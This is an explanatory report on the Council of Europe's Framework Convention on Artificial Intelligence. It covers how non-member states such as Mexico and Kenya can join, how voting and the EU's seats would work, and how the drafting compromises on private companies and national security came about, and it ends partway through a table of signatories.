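# The Council of Europe AI Convention's Opening to Non-Member States

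## What is the convention, and why does it reach beyond Europe?

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (treaty no. 225, "the convention") is a treaty that commits the governments that join it to keep the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, which drew it up, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Argentina, helped negotiate the convention and may sign it. It will enter into force only after five signatories have ratified it, and too few have done so.

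### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is not part of the European Union, though people mix the two up often enough that there is a web page on the subject, the Council of Europe's *Do not get confused*. Founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, the organisation has 46 member states and exists to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and for the court that enforces it. The European Union has 27 members and makes law for them, including its own AI Act. All 27 also belong to the Council of Europe, alongside 19 states outside the Union, such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland and Ukraine. (The European Council, to complicate matters, is an EU body: the leaders of the 27.)

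The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's main decision-making body, has a representative from each member state and adopts the organisation's treaties. Adoption fixes a treaty's text but does not bind anyone. The Council of Europe's *About Treaties* explains that these conventions are not acts of the organisation itself and owe their legal existence to the states that sign and ratify them. Member states can therefore choose not to join a Council of Europe treaty, and states outside Europe can join one.

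States join the convention in steps. Japan, for example, signed it on 11 February 2025, as the Dutch government records in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. By signing, a state announces that it intends to join. According to the Council of Europe's treaty glossary, the state is not yet bound to carry out the treaty, but it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. If Japan later ratifies the convention, it consents to be bound, and it becomes a Party, with duties it must perform, once the convention is in force for it. Some states use acceptance or approval instead of ratification, and the convention treats all three alike.

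Ghana could not follow that route, because it took no part in drafting the convention and has no right to sign. It would need an invitation and would then join by accession. A Council of Europe leaflet describes accession as a single act that requires no prior signature and has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even official pages use these words loosely. The Council of Europe's page on the convention lists the European Union under "Parties" because the Union has ratified it. The glossary defines a Party as a state or organisation for which the treaty is already in force, so the listing is premature.

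### What Parties must do

The convention sets out general duties and leaves each Party to choose the means. Under the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024), Parties must give effect to a list of principles from an AI system's design to its retirement: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. They must provide remedies where AI leads to human rights violations, which includes documenting systems that could significantly affect those rights, giving affected people enough information to contest a decision where appropriate, and offering them somewhere to complain. Parties must also seek to ensure, as the context requires, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. They must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate harm to human rights,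 democracy and the rule of law, and must repeat this work as a system changes. Each Party needs at least one oversight body that works independently and impartially, with adequate powers, expertise and resources. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each Party reports on its progress to the Conference of the Parties, the body of Parties' representatives that will follow up on how the convention is applied.

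Because most of these duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, a government that already has suitable laws on discrimination or data protection may rely on them. The drafters' commentary, known as the explanatory report, confirms this reading; Rotenberg (2025) reprints it in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. (Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, took part in the drafting.) The commentary is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is the best guide to what the negotiators meant. According to the commentary, the convention creates no new human rights but applies each Party's existing obligations to a new technology.

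The convention also does not regulate AI technology as such. It does not limit the capabilities of advanced systems, cap the computing power used to train them, or require developers to obtain a licence. The nearest provision is Article 16, which requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the Party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not require the Party to impose one. The convention does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with those same values. Training a model far more capable than any that now exists would therefore not, by itself, ordinarily fall under the convention.

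### From feasibility study to signature

Work began in 2019, when the Committee of Ministers set up an expert committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI adopted its final paper in December 2021. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in January 2022 with instructions to negotiate a text.

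Early in the process, in June 2022, the ministers' deputies told the drafting committee to move quickly on a binding instrument "open to participation by non-member States", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The negotiations overran the deadline of 15 November 2023 set in the committee's first mandate, and its second mandate moved the date to 30 April 2024. The committee approved the draft at its meeting on 11–14 March 2024 and sent it up for adoption, according to the Council of Europe's report *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024).

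The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, during a conference of justice ministers. Nine states and the European Union signed that day. Two of those states, the United States and Israel, are not members of the Council of Europe.

### The eleven outside negotiators

Five of the eleven non-member negotiators are observer states of the Council of Europe: Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The other six are Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay.

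Observer status is a standing relationship with the whole Council of Europe, and it long predates the organisation's work on AI. The Council's *Canada // Observer State* dates the Holy See's status to 1970, that of the United States, Canada and Japan to 1996, and Mexico's to 1999. An observer state may send representatives to expert committees and to conferences of specialist ministers. According to CVCE, a research archive on European integration, it has no seat on the Committee of Ministers or in the Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians, unless one of those bodies decides otherwise.

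Israel is not an observer state of the Council of Europe, though writers often count it as one. The organisation's membership page lists only five observer states, and its account of the drafting groups Israel with the five other states that lack that status. Israel obtained observer status on the AI committee, which is much narrower. *The Jerusalem Post* reported this under the headline *Israel obtains observer status on European AI committee*, and described Israel as joining Canada, the United States, Japan, Mexico and the Vatican there. The explanatory report adds to the confusion by describing all eleven non-member states as having participated "as observer States".

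The committee's mandates show the same division and suggest that the six joined at different times. Of the six, only Israel is in the mandate that took effect in 2022, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021). The next mandate, the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), adds Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay. Australia is in neither mandate but is listed on the committee's web page, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. According to that page, further observers joined after the mandate was published, so Australia probably joined in the last months of drafting.

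That web page can also mislead because it lists fourteen observer states, including Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana. Ghana became an observer only on 30 April 2025, almost a year after the convention was adopted, according to the Council of Europe's *Ghana Becomes Second African State to Join CAI as an Observer* (2025). A Treaty Office note from the Council of Europe (2025) lists only the other eleven as having taken part in the drafting.

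### A seat without a vote

Each of the 46 member states had one vote in the drafting committee. The eleven outside states had none and attended at their own expense. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), which set the general rules for such committees, classed the five observer states as "participants" and other outside states as "observers". The two categories differed mainly in how states were admitted. The five could attend because of their existing status, while a state without it needed the approval of two-thirds of all the representatives entitled to sit on the Committee of Ministers.

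Outside states had no vote, but the same rules gave them other ways to take part. They received the committee's documents on an equal basis with members and could propose wording, which the committee could vote on if a member state sponsored it. More important, a committee of this type does not settle matters of substance by voting. It aims for unanimous recommendations, and makes a majority recommendation with the dissents noted only if unanimity proves impossible. Because the committee keeps talking until nobody objects, a delegation without a vote loses less than it would in a parliament.

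The committee also let non-member states take part in drafting the text. In September 2022 it created a Drafting Group limited to "potential Parties" to the convention, which included non-member states that might one day join but excluded civil society organisations, even though they were observers to the committee. Several of these organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and Rotenberg's centre, protested at the next full meeting and asked at least to watch the drafting sessions. Four member states spoke in favour of closer observation. According to the report of the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the committee kept its rule, but the chair promised the excluded groups a chance to comment before and after each drafting session. The chair noted that it was up to the voting members to decide whether to revise the arrangement.

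Final adoption was also up to members alone, because no outside state sits on the Committee of Ministers. But the eleven non-member states could walk away from the treaty, and its sponsors wanted it to be global. Critics and defenders of the convention still disagree about how much the drafters conceded for that reason.

### The global aim in the text

The great majority of Council of Europe conventions allow non-members to join, usually by invitation. The usual model is the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which had 76 Parties when Rotenberg wrote in 2025, far more than the organisation has members. The AI convention is meant to do more than allow non-members to join.

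The convention's global aim appears first in the preamble, where the signatories say they are convinced of the need for "a globally applicable legal framework" of common principles and rules. The explanatory report also describes the result as a common legal framework "at the global level". The definition of an AI system reflects the same aim. The drafters took it from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that extends well beyond Europe, partly so that different countries' rules would use the same terms.

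Article 25 encourages Parties, "as appropriate", to help states outside the convention act consistently with its terms and become Parties. It also encourages them to include such states in exchanges of information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because this is encouragement and not an obligation, a Party that recruited no other states would not be in breach. Still, the article gives existing Parties a role in enlarging the treaty, and even a state that never joins could receive help under it.

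The convention is intended for states anywhere in the world, but only those that share certain political values. Its preamble refers to extending co-operation "to other States that share the same values". When the ministers adopted the text, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, called it a "global treaty" and a standard supported by states on different continents "which share the same values".

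Article 30 allows Council of Europe member states, the European Union and the non-member states that helped draft the convention to sign it. Every other state must wait for the convention to enter into force, and then for an invitation. Some official descriptions omit this restriction. For example, Mario Hernández Ramos, who chaired the drafting committee after the convention was finished, referred on the committee's page to the Council of Europe's "universal vocation" and described the convention as open for signature by non-member states whether or not they had taken part in the negotiations.

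## How can a non-member state join, and what standing does it get?

Mexico and Kenya are both outside the Council of Europe, but the convention gives them different ways to join. Mexico took part in the drafting, so Article 30 lets it sign at any time without permission and ratify when it is ready. Kenya did not take part, so it needs an invitation under Article 31, to which every existing Party must agree. It cannot be invited yet because the convention has only two of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

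### Mexico: sign and ratify

After signing, Mexico would deposit an instrument of ratification with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Under the treaty text published by the Council of Europe, a state that ratifies after the convention has entered into force is bound from the first day of the month following a three-month wait from the date of deposit. If Mexico deposited its instrument on 10 March, the three months would end on 10 June and Mexico would become a Party on 1 July. If Mexico ratified before entry into force, while the convention still had fewer than five ratifications, its ratification would count towards the five.

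Mexico cannot join by accession, the one-step route, because Article 31 limits it to states that did not help draft the convention. States that helped draft it, as Mexico did, can join only by signing and then ratifying.

### Kenya: wait for an invitation

The Treaty Office of the Council of Europe set out the invitation procedure in a note of January 2025. Once the convention is in force, it would run like this for Kenya:

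1. Kenya asks. The Committee of Ministers may invite a state on its own initiative, but by custom the state writes first. The letter goes to the Secretary General and comes from the foreign minister, or from a diplomat acting on the government's instructions.
2. The Secretariat consults all 46 member states, whether or not they have joined the convention, and at the same time any Parties from outside the organisation. It does this before putting the request on the Committee's formal agenda.
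3. The Committee's Rapporteur Group on Legal Co-operation examines the request and passes it to the full Committee.
4. The Committee decides. An invitation needs the consent of every Party, a special majority on the Committee, and a yes from every Party that has a seat there.
5. The Secretariat notifies Kenya. The invitation lapses after five years, a limit the Committee adopted in April 2013 for all such invitations.
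6. Kenya completes its domestic procedures and deposits an instrument of accession in Strasbourg, normally in person, with a translation into English or French if it needs one. It must make any reservation at this point and not later. The convention allows only one, for federal states.
7. The same three-month wait applies as for Mexico.

Article 20.d of the Statute, the Council of Europe's founding treaty (1949), sets the special majority. Two-thirds of the representatives who vote must be in favour, and those in favour must also make up more than half of all the representatives entitled to sit on the Committee. Each of the 46 members has one vote, so an invitation needs at least 24. If everyone voted, Kenya would need 31. If 16 representatives did not vote, two-thirds of the other 30 would be 20, but Kenya would still need 24. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes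 this as a two-thirds majority, which leaves out the second requirement.

Kenya could probably win the support of 31 governments, but unanimity among the Parties is harder because any one of them can block an invitation. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which has ratified, could block Kenya by refusing consent or by voting no on the Committee. Japan has no seat on the Committee, but if it becomes a Party it could block Kenya by withholding consent, and so could the European Union. If only the EU joins, on behalf of its members, France would have one of the Committee's 46 votes and could not block Kenya by itself, although it would have a say in the EU's position. Article 31 lists no criteria for applicants and does not require a Party to give reasons for refusing.

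Until the convention is in force, a state in Kenya's position can at most observe the committee work on it. The new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies looks after the convention until the Conference of the Parties exists. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) let certain outside states attend as observers, without a vote and at their own expense. Egypt and South Korea had both asked for observer status by April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Observer status would not give either state the right to sign the convention.

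### What a non-member Party gets, and what it pays

Once they had joined, Mexico and Kenya would have the same standing. Each would sit in the Conference of the Parties, where the Council of Europe intends all Parties to have "equal participation" in decisions. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the convention, which the drafters expected Parties to take into account in good faith. It can also propose amendments and help settle disputes if the Parties concerned agree. A majority of Parties can require it to meet. Non-member states that join report on their progress on the same schedule as other Parties.

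Non-member Parties also make their own contributions, while member states cover their share through the organisation's ordinary budget. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)6* (2022), a non-member pays a share of the convention's yearly staff and operating costs after 27% is added for administration. Its share is the one it would have if it were on the scale that divides the ordinary budget among members. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI convention costs €600,000 a year. Administration brings this to €762,000, so a state with a 2% share would owe €15,240, a trivial sum for most governments. A state with a 0.5% share would owe €3,810 by the formula, but the minimum contribution was €7,530 in 2022 and rises each year with French inflation.

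The formula may not determine the contribution, because Article 23(7) of the final text requires the Committee of Ministers and the non-member to set it jointly. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) had left the amount to the Committee, with the words "in agreement with that Party" still in brackets, meaning that negotiators had not yet agreed on them.

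A non-member Party could lose some or all of its role in the Conference of the Parties. Under Article 23(8), the Conference may restrict a state's participation if the Council of Europe has expelled it for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles, the rule of law and human rights. The drafters probably had Russia in mind, whose membership ended in March 2022. For a Party that was never a member, the trigger is a decision by the Committee of Ministers, where it has no vote, to cease relations with it on similar grounds. It would still have all of a Party's duties, including its financial contribution, unless it chose to withdraw, which any Party can do at three months' notice.

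Amendments also need the approval of the Committee of Ministers, even if every Party supports them. Any Party, the Conference or the Committee may propose one. The Conference gives its opinion on proposals other than its own before the Committee decides. Every Party must then accept the approved amendment, which takes effect thirty days after the last acceptance. Mexico, as a Party, could therefore propose an amendment and veto anyone else's, but it would have no vote in the Committee, while member states that had never joined the convention would.

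The missing vote may not matter much in practice, since the drafters meant this procedure for minor technical changes and expected to make larger ones through separate protocols. The veto also matters more to a non-member than the vote, because nobody can change its obligations under the convention without its agreement.

### How many votes will the European Union have?

The convention leaves the Conference's voting method to rules of procedure, which the Conference must adopt by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. Consensus here means adoption without a formal vote when nobody maintains an objection. The convention provides no default if the Parties fail to agree.

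They may well find it difficult, because the EU wants 27 votes. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) records this aim. It is the decision by which the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the EU's governments and separate from the Council of Europe, approved ratification. The decision treats the convention's subject as one on which only the Union may make treaties, because the convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act, so only the Union should become a Party. But a single Party with one vote would give 27 countries, well over half the Council of Europe's membership, the same weight as Monaco. If the EU cannot get 27 votes, the decision calls on the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose that member states be empowered to join alongside the Union. Those states would need no invitation, because Article 30 already lets them sign.

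The drafters had tried to settle the question in the Council of Europe's draft of December 2023. A bracketed clause gave the EU as many votes as it had member states that were Parties, and barred the Union and those states from both voting on the same matter. The clause is not in the final text. Read literally, it would now give the EU no votes, because the Union is the sole Party and none of its member states is a Party.

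Other treaties offer little support for the EU's request. KEI (2024) compared voting rights and noted that the EU has one vote in the assembly of the Marrakesh Treaty, which eases copyright rules for blind readers. The Council of Europe's protocol modernising its data protection treaty also has a general rule of one vote per Party.

With 27 votes, the EU could outweigh non-member states such as Mexico or Japan. The convention could enter into force with only five Parties. If the EU were one of them and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. It could outvote all the other Parties together until at least 27 of them had joined. Even if every state entitled to sign joined, the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU and the 11 non-member states that negotiated the convention would have only 30 votes together. The EU would then need two allies for a simple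 majority, and the other Parties could not reach a two-thirds majority against it. That would be hard to reconcile with the "equal participation" that the explanatory report promises, though the Conference could soften the effect by taking most decisions by consensus.

The fallback would change the vote count very little. The 27 EU member states would have one vote each, for the same total of 27, and EU law would oblige them to co-ordinate their positions. But the fallback would be worse for states still outside, because every new Party can block invitations. Kenya, for example, would need separate consent from all 27 member states, where it now needs only the EU's. Amendments would also need up to 27 more acceptances.

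Non-members would have most weight if the EU accepted one vote and its member states stayed out. The Commission has not ruled that out. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024), it promised to strive for 27 votes but said only that it would otherwise consider "other appropriate courses of action". France replied in the same document that those other courses had to follow if the EU did not get 27 votes, and Portugal called the 27 votes a matter of the greatest importance. I do not expect the EU's governments to settle for one vote.

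The Conference must adopt its rules by consensus within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force. A single non-member state could therefore block rules backed by 27 votes, but only if it is already a Party when the Conference decides on them. Japan and Canada can meet that condition by ratifying in time, but Kenya almost certainly cannot, because it can't be invited until the Convention enters into force and the procedure that follows is slow. Kenya will probably join under whatever rules the first Parties agree.

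### Has the invitation route worked before?

The best precedent is the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose accession clause, Article 37, is almost identical. Both clauses require the unanimous consent of the existing Parties, the Article 20.d majority, and a unanimous vote of the Parties represented on the Committee of Ministers.

Despite this, the treaty has grown to 84 Parties. Papua New Guinea acceded on 6 May 2026 and became the 82nd, by the count in the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Seychelles followed on 17 September and Kazakhstan on 14 October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*, though the treaty will bind Seychelles only from 1 January 2027 and Kazakhstan from 1 February. Every Council of Europe member except Ireland has joined, so 39 of the 84 Parties are non-members, all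 of them outside Europe except for a small part of Kazakhstan. Only three of the 39, Canada, Japan and the United States, had helped negotiate the treaty and could sign it by right. The other 36 needed an invitation that any Party could have blocked.

States can also take years to use an invitation. Thirteen states held one in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Kenya and Mexico are both on that list and have the same status under the Cybercrime Convention. Invitations now expire after five years, so the one Kenya holds, which runs to October 2029, must date from about October 2024. Kenya's Cabinet approved accession in February 2026. Mexico's invitation has no expiry date, probably because it predates the five-year limit. If so, Mexico has left it unused for more than thirteen years. Kazakhstan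 took about three and a half years to act on its invitation, and Seychelles about fifteen months. Domestic delays seem to have held up more of these states than the veto did.

This evidence is incomplete, though, because the Secretariat sounds out governments before a request reaches the formal agenda, and a refusal at that stage might never become public. The 36 successes show that unanimity is attainable, but not how often it fails.

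Convention 108, the data protection treaty, is a less encouraging case. It opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1985, but the first state from outside Europe, Uruguay, joined only in 2013. By 2025 all 46 Council of Europe members were Parties, but only nine other states were. One of the nine was Russia, which had joined as a member and remained a Party after its expulsion. The treaty's accession clause was, if anything, easier to satisfy. It required unanimity only among Parties with a seat on the Committee of Ministers, so non-member Parties had no veto.

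I think the difference between the two treaties has little to do with the procedure for joining and more to do with what a state gets by joining. Kenya's Prime Cabinet Secretary, Musalia Mudavadi, told Parliament that the Budapest Convention would help investigators obtain electronic evidence held abroad, as Mwanaspoti's *Kenya to share cybercrime information with 76 nations* reported. Members also get a network of contact points that answer urgent requests around the clock. Convention 108 has a less direct benefit, which is that the EU considers membership when deciding whether personal data may flow freely to a country.

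The AI convention resembles Convention 108 more than the Budapest Convention in this respect. Governments that join agree to regulate AI at home, and in return they get a forum and an exchange of information. Under Article 25, some of these benefits are also available to states that never join.

The AI Convention's standard for admission is also vaguer than the Budapest Convention's. An applicant to the Budapest Convention can show a law or draft law that covers the crimes and police powers in the treaty, which the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* lists as the first step. Compliance with an AI treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law depends much more on judgement. A Party that distrusts an applicant's government would therefore find it easier to refuse, and under Article 31 one Party's refusal is enough to block accession.

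## Did keeping outside states on board weaken the text?

Keeping outside states on board accounts for part of the text's weakness. The United States, supported by Japan, Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom, persuaded the drafters to loosen the convention's rules on private companies. Even this was not purely a concession to outsiders, because the United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe. The treaty's other large gap, the exemption for national security, was a European demand that the United States opposed.

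Before the text was final, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) described an American-led push to exclude companies and warned that the treaty might end up "not worth the paper it is written on". The successive drafts show how the text changed. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, gives the fullest account of who wanted what, based on interviews with seven people, including a government negotiator, a European Commission official and a civil society representative.

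### What the early drafts covered

The chair of the drafting committee proposed the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It covered public bodies and companies, excluded only national defence and allowed no reservations. It gave people a right to human review of AI decisions that affected their rights. It also banned some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions.

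The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the chair produced in January 2023, no longer contained the list of bans. It only required parties to make it possible to impose a ban. It still included the right to human review, which is missing from the articles of the final convention.

Outside states may have wanted these cuts, but there is no evidence that they asked for them. Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiations to spring 2023, after the bans had disappeared. Both drafts were also the chair's proposals, and no government had accepted their terms. Comparing the final convention with those drafts therefore overstates what the negotiators gave away.

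The Council of Europe published its next text, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in July. *International Collaboration in AI Governance* (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023), a paper by six Japanese academics advising their government, compares it with the January version and finds that each Party could now interpret the coverage of companies in light of its own constitution and laws. The July draft also allowed exceptions to its principles on grounds including national security, public safety, health and morals, and important economic interests of the state. The final convention dropped most of these exceptions, so in that respect it is stricter than the July draft.

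### Who wanted companies left out?

According to Hoxtell, American officials said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration's executive order applied largely to federal agencies. The Americans therefore wanted the convention to cover other companies only if a Party opted in, while the European Commission wanted it to cover them unless a Party opted out.

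The dispute brought the committee's meeting of 23–26 January 2024 to a stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a note by the law firm Akin. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), citing media reports, lists the same states except Canada, and Hoxtell lists them all except Israel. Together, the three accounts name four of the eleven non-member states in the negotiations.

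The EU could compromise on the text because its own AI Act would bind companies in the Union whatever the convention required. Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text. The compromise mattered more for people in countries without a similar law.

Companies do not seem to have felt threatened by the treaty. Their representatives attended far fewer of the committee's full meetings after the July 2023 draft appeared, and American firms expected no new rules from it.

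### What did the compromise require?

Under Article 3(1)(a), a Party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires a Party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. The Party can either apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

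Hoxtell calls this an opt-in and writes in places that the treaty excludes private-sector uses of AI. That goes too far, because a pure opt-in would let a Party ignore companies altogether. Article 3 obliges every Party to address the risks companies create, and Article 24 obliges it to report on what it has done. A Party also may not use the flexibility to limit its existing international human rights obligations.

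Still, the duty is light, since a Party need not pass any new law and may rely on administrative or even voluntary measures, according to the explanatory report, which Rotenberg reprints. The drafters expected Parties that take this route to develop their approach over time but set no deadline. A Party could also move the other way, applying the full rules to companies now and changing its declaration later.

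The protection for existing human rights obligations is also weaker in some countries than in others, because it preserves only the duties a state already has. Norway is subject to the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights, while Japan and the United States are not.

The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always held that a treaty should cover private actors. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* quotes PACE as regretting that the draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application* reports that PACE also called on member states to apply the convention fully to companies. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* similarly objected that states could "pick and choose".

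In a statement that CAIDP reproduces, the Council of Europe replied that differences between the world's legal systems made the choice necessary. Those differences are a good reason to let Parties choose their own legal means, but they do not explain why voluntary measures should be enough.

Only three declarations on companies appeared in late October 2026 in the Dutch government's record of the Council of Europe convention:

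- **Norway** declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- **Ukraine** chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025, but did not specify them.
- **The EU** declared when it ratified in May 2026 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act.

The only state known to have used the flexibility Washington wanted is a member of the Council of Europe. No declaration from a non-member signatory is on record, but those states can wait until they ratify to make one. Bosnia and Herzegovina had to declare its choice by the time it ratified, but the Dutch record does not yet include that ratification, so it does not show which option Bosnia chose.

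### How would the two options treat a hiring system?

Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to rank job applicants, and the system gives lower scores to people with career breaks, most of whom are women. The explanatory report lists recruitment among the uses of AI that can affect human rights.

If the chain operated in Norway and Norway had ratified the convention, Norway would have to apply the convention's rules on equality, transparency, remedies and risk to the chain. It would need measures to ensure that someone documented the system, assessed it for bias and, where appropriate, tested it before first use. A rejected applicant should be able to complain to an authority and, where appropriate, get enough information to contest the decision. These duties would apply to the chain through Norwegian law or other national measures, because the convention binds states, not companies.

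A country that chose other measures could rely on its existing discrimination law and publish voluntary guidance for employers. The applicant could still sue if national law allowed it. But she might never learn that software had ranked her, and the convention would not clearly oblige the country to give her access to the records she needed to prove discrimination. The country would have to describe its measures in its reports to the Conference of the Parties.

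If the same system screened applicants for a government ministry, the full convention would apply in both countries, even if a private contractor ran it.

The January 2023 draft would have given the supermarket job applicant more than the "other measures" option does. It listed employment among the essential areas where AI had to be compatible with human rights law, to the extent that the law already bound private actors. It also provided for human review of decisions affecting her rights.

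### Security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2), Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

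The June 2022 draft had no such exemption. It allowed Parties to restrict some individual rights for national security, but only where necessary and proportionate. According to CAIDP, civil society groups wanted to keep that approach or leave national security out of the text. They also opposed blanket exemptions in the joint statement *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (ECNL, 2023) and the open letter *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* (ARTICLE 19).

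The EU would not agree to cover national security in the convention. Its governments had insisted on keeping it out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted it covered, partly so that a country such as China could not join without accepting limits on its security activities. Hoxtell's sources for the EU's position included a Commission official, which makes that part of the account more credible.

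The exclusion of national defence was not a concession to outside states either. It was in the first draft, and the final wording comes from the Council of Europe's Statute, which places defence outside the organisation's remit.

The first draft covered research, but the final text exempts most of it. Civil society groups wanted clear duties from the earliest stages of development. Governments broadly resisted because they feared stifling innovation, and Hoxtell does not report a split between European and outside governments on this. The exemption is also narrower than it looks, because under the explanatory report, a system should in principle comply with the convention once it is made available, including in how the developer designed it.

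### Federal states and domestic law

The convention permits only one reservation, for federal states, which was not in the early drafts. The explanatory report links it to the goal of getting as many states as possible to join. The Budapest Convention has a similar clause.

If Canada made the reservation for federal states, the convention would still bind its federal government, but the provinces regulate most private employment. The federal government might therefore only have to inform Ontario of the provisions relevant to a supermarket's hiring system, recommend them and encourage the province to act. Canada and the United States have not made the reservation but could still do so when they ratify. Switzerland, a member state, could do the same, so the clause does not serve only non-member states.

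References to domestic law could also weaken the text, because a government might use them to excuse itself from its duties. The final text is better on this point than the January 2023 draft, which used the phrase "in accordance with its domestic law" ten times. The convention uses it once, alongside international obligations, in the article on children and people with disabilities. Other references to domestic law remain, but according to the explanatory report they do not excuse a Party from its international duties.

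### Were the critics shut out?

Civil society groups protested at their exclusion from the Drafting Group. Hoxtell found that the Commission at first favoured letting them in, but dropped that position when some EU governments sided with the United States and the United Kingdom. Governments said a closed group would work faster and speak more candidly, since negotiating positions had been leaking.

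The groups had little time to comment on drafts, but Hoxtell credits them with helping to secure the risk assessments in Article 16 and the wording that ties national security activities to human rights law.

A civil society statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) objected to turning existing rights into "mere principles". Article 21 partly answers this objection by providing that nothing in the convention may limit rights people already have. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, raised concerns in March 2024 about the convention's scope, clarity and lack of clear prohibitions, according to CAIDP. The convention's defenders can answer the concern about prohibitions only by pointing to Article 22, which allows a Party to give people more protection than the convention requires.

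### What did flexibility offer a non-member?

Ema and colleagues wrote in October 2023, five months before the committee finished the text, so their advice is now mainly of historical interest. They urged Japan to negotiate actively and to use the convention to spread AI rules based on values shared by the G7, a group of large advanced democracies. But the draft repeatedly referred to domestic law, and Japan governed AI mostly through guidelines. Ema and colleagues advised the government to find out whether guidelines would count as domestic law and, if not, to seek different wording.

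They also worried that Japan might need new legislation to use the exceptions in the July 2023 draft, which covered only what domestic law and international obligations "already" permitted. They suggested pressing for the removal of "already" if necessary.

The final convention eased both problems. It dropped the list of exceptions that contained the word "already", and the explanatory report accepts guidance and other non-binding measures as ways to carry out the treaty. It is unclear whether Japan's government secured either change, but both made it easier for Japan to join.

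The drawbacks of a more flexible text are justified only if states ratify it. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to do so under the Trump administration. Even if it never does, every other Party can still use the option the United States fought for.

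## Who has joined, and how far does the treaty reach?

Twenty states and the European Union have signed the convention, but only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified it. It needs three more ratifications to enter into force, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states. The five signatories from outside the organisation can therefore help bring it into force, but not on their own.

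### The 21 signatories

This was the position on 2 December 2026, according to the Dutch government's record of the Council of Europe convention and the Treaty Office's own lists:

| Signed | Council of Europe member states | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | European Union (ratified 15 May 2026), Israel, United States |
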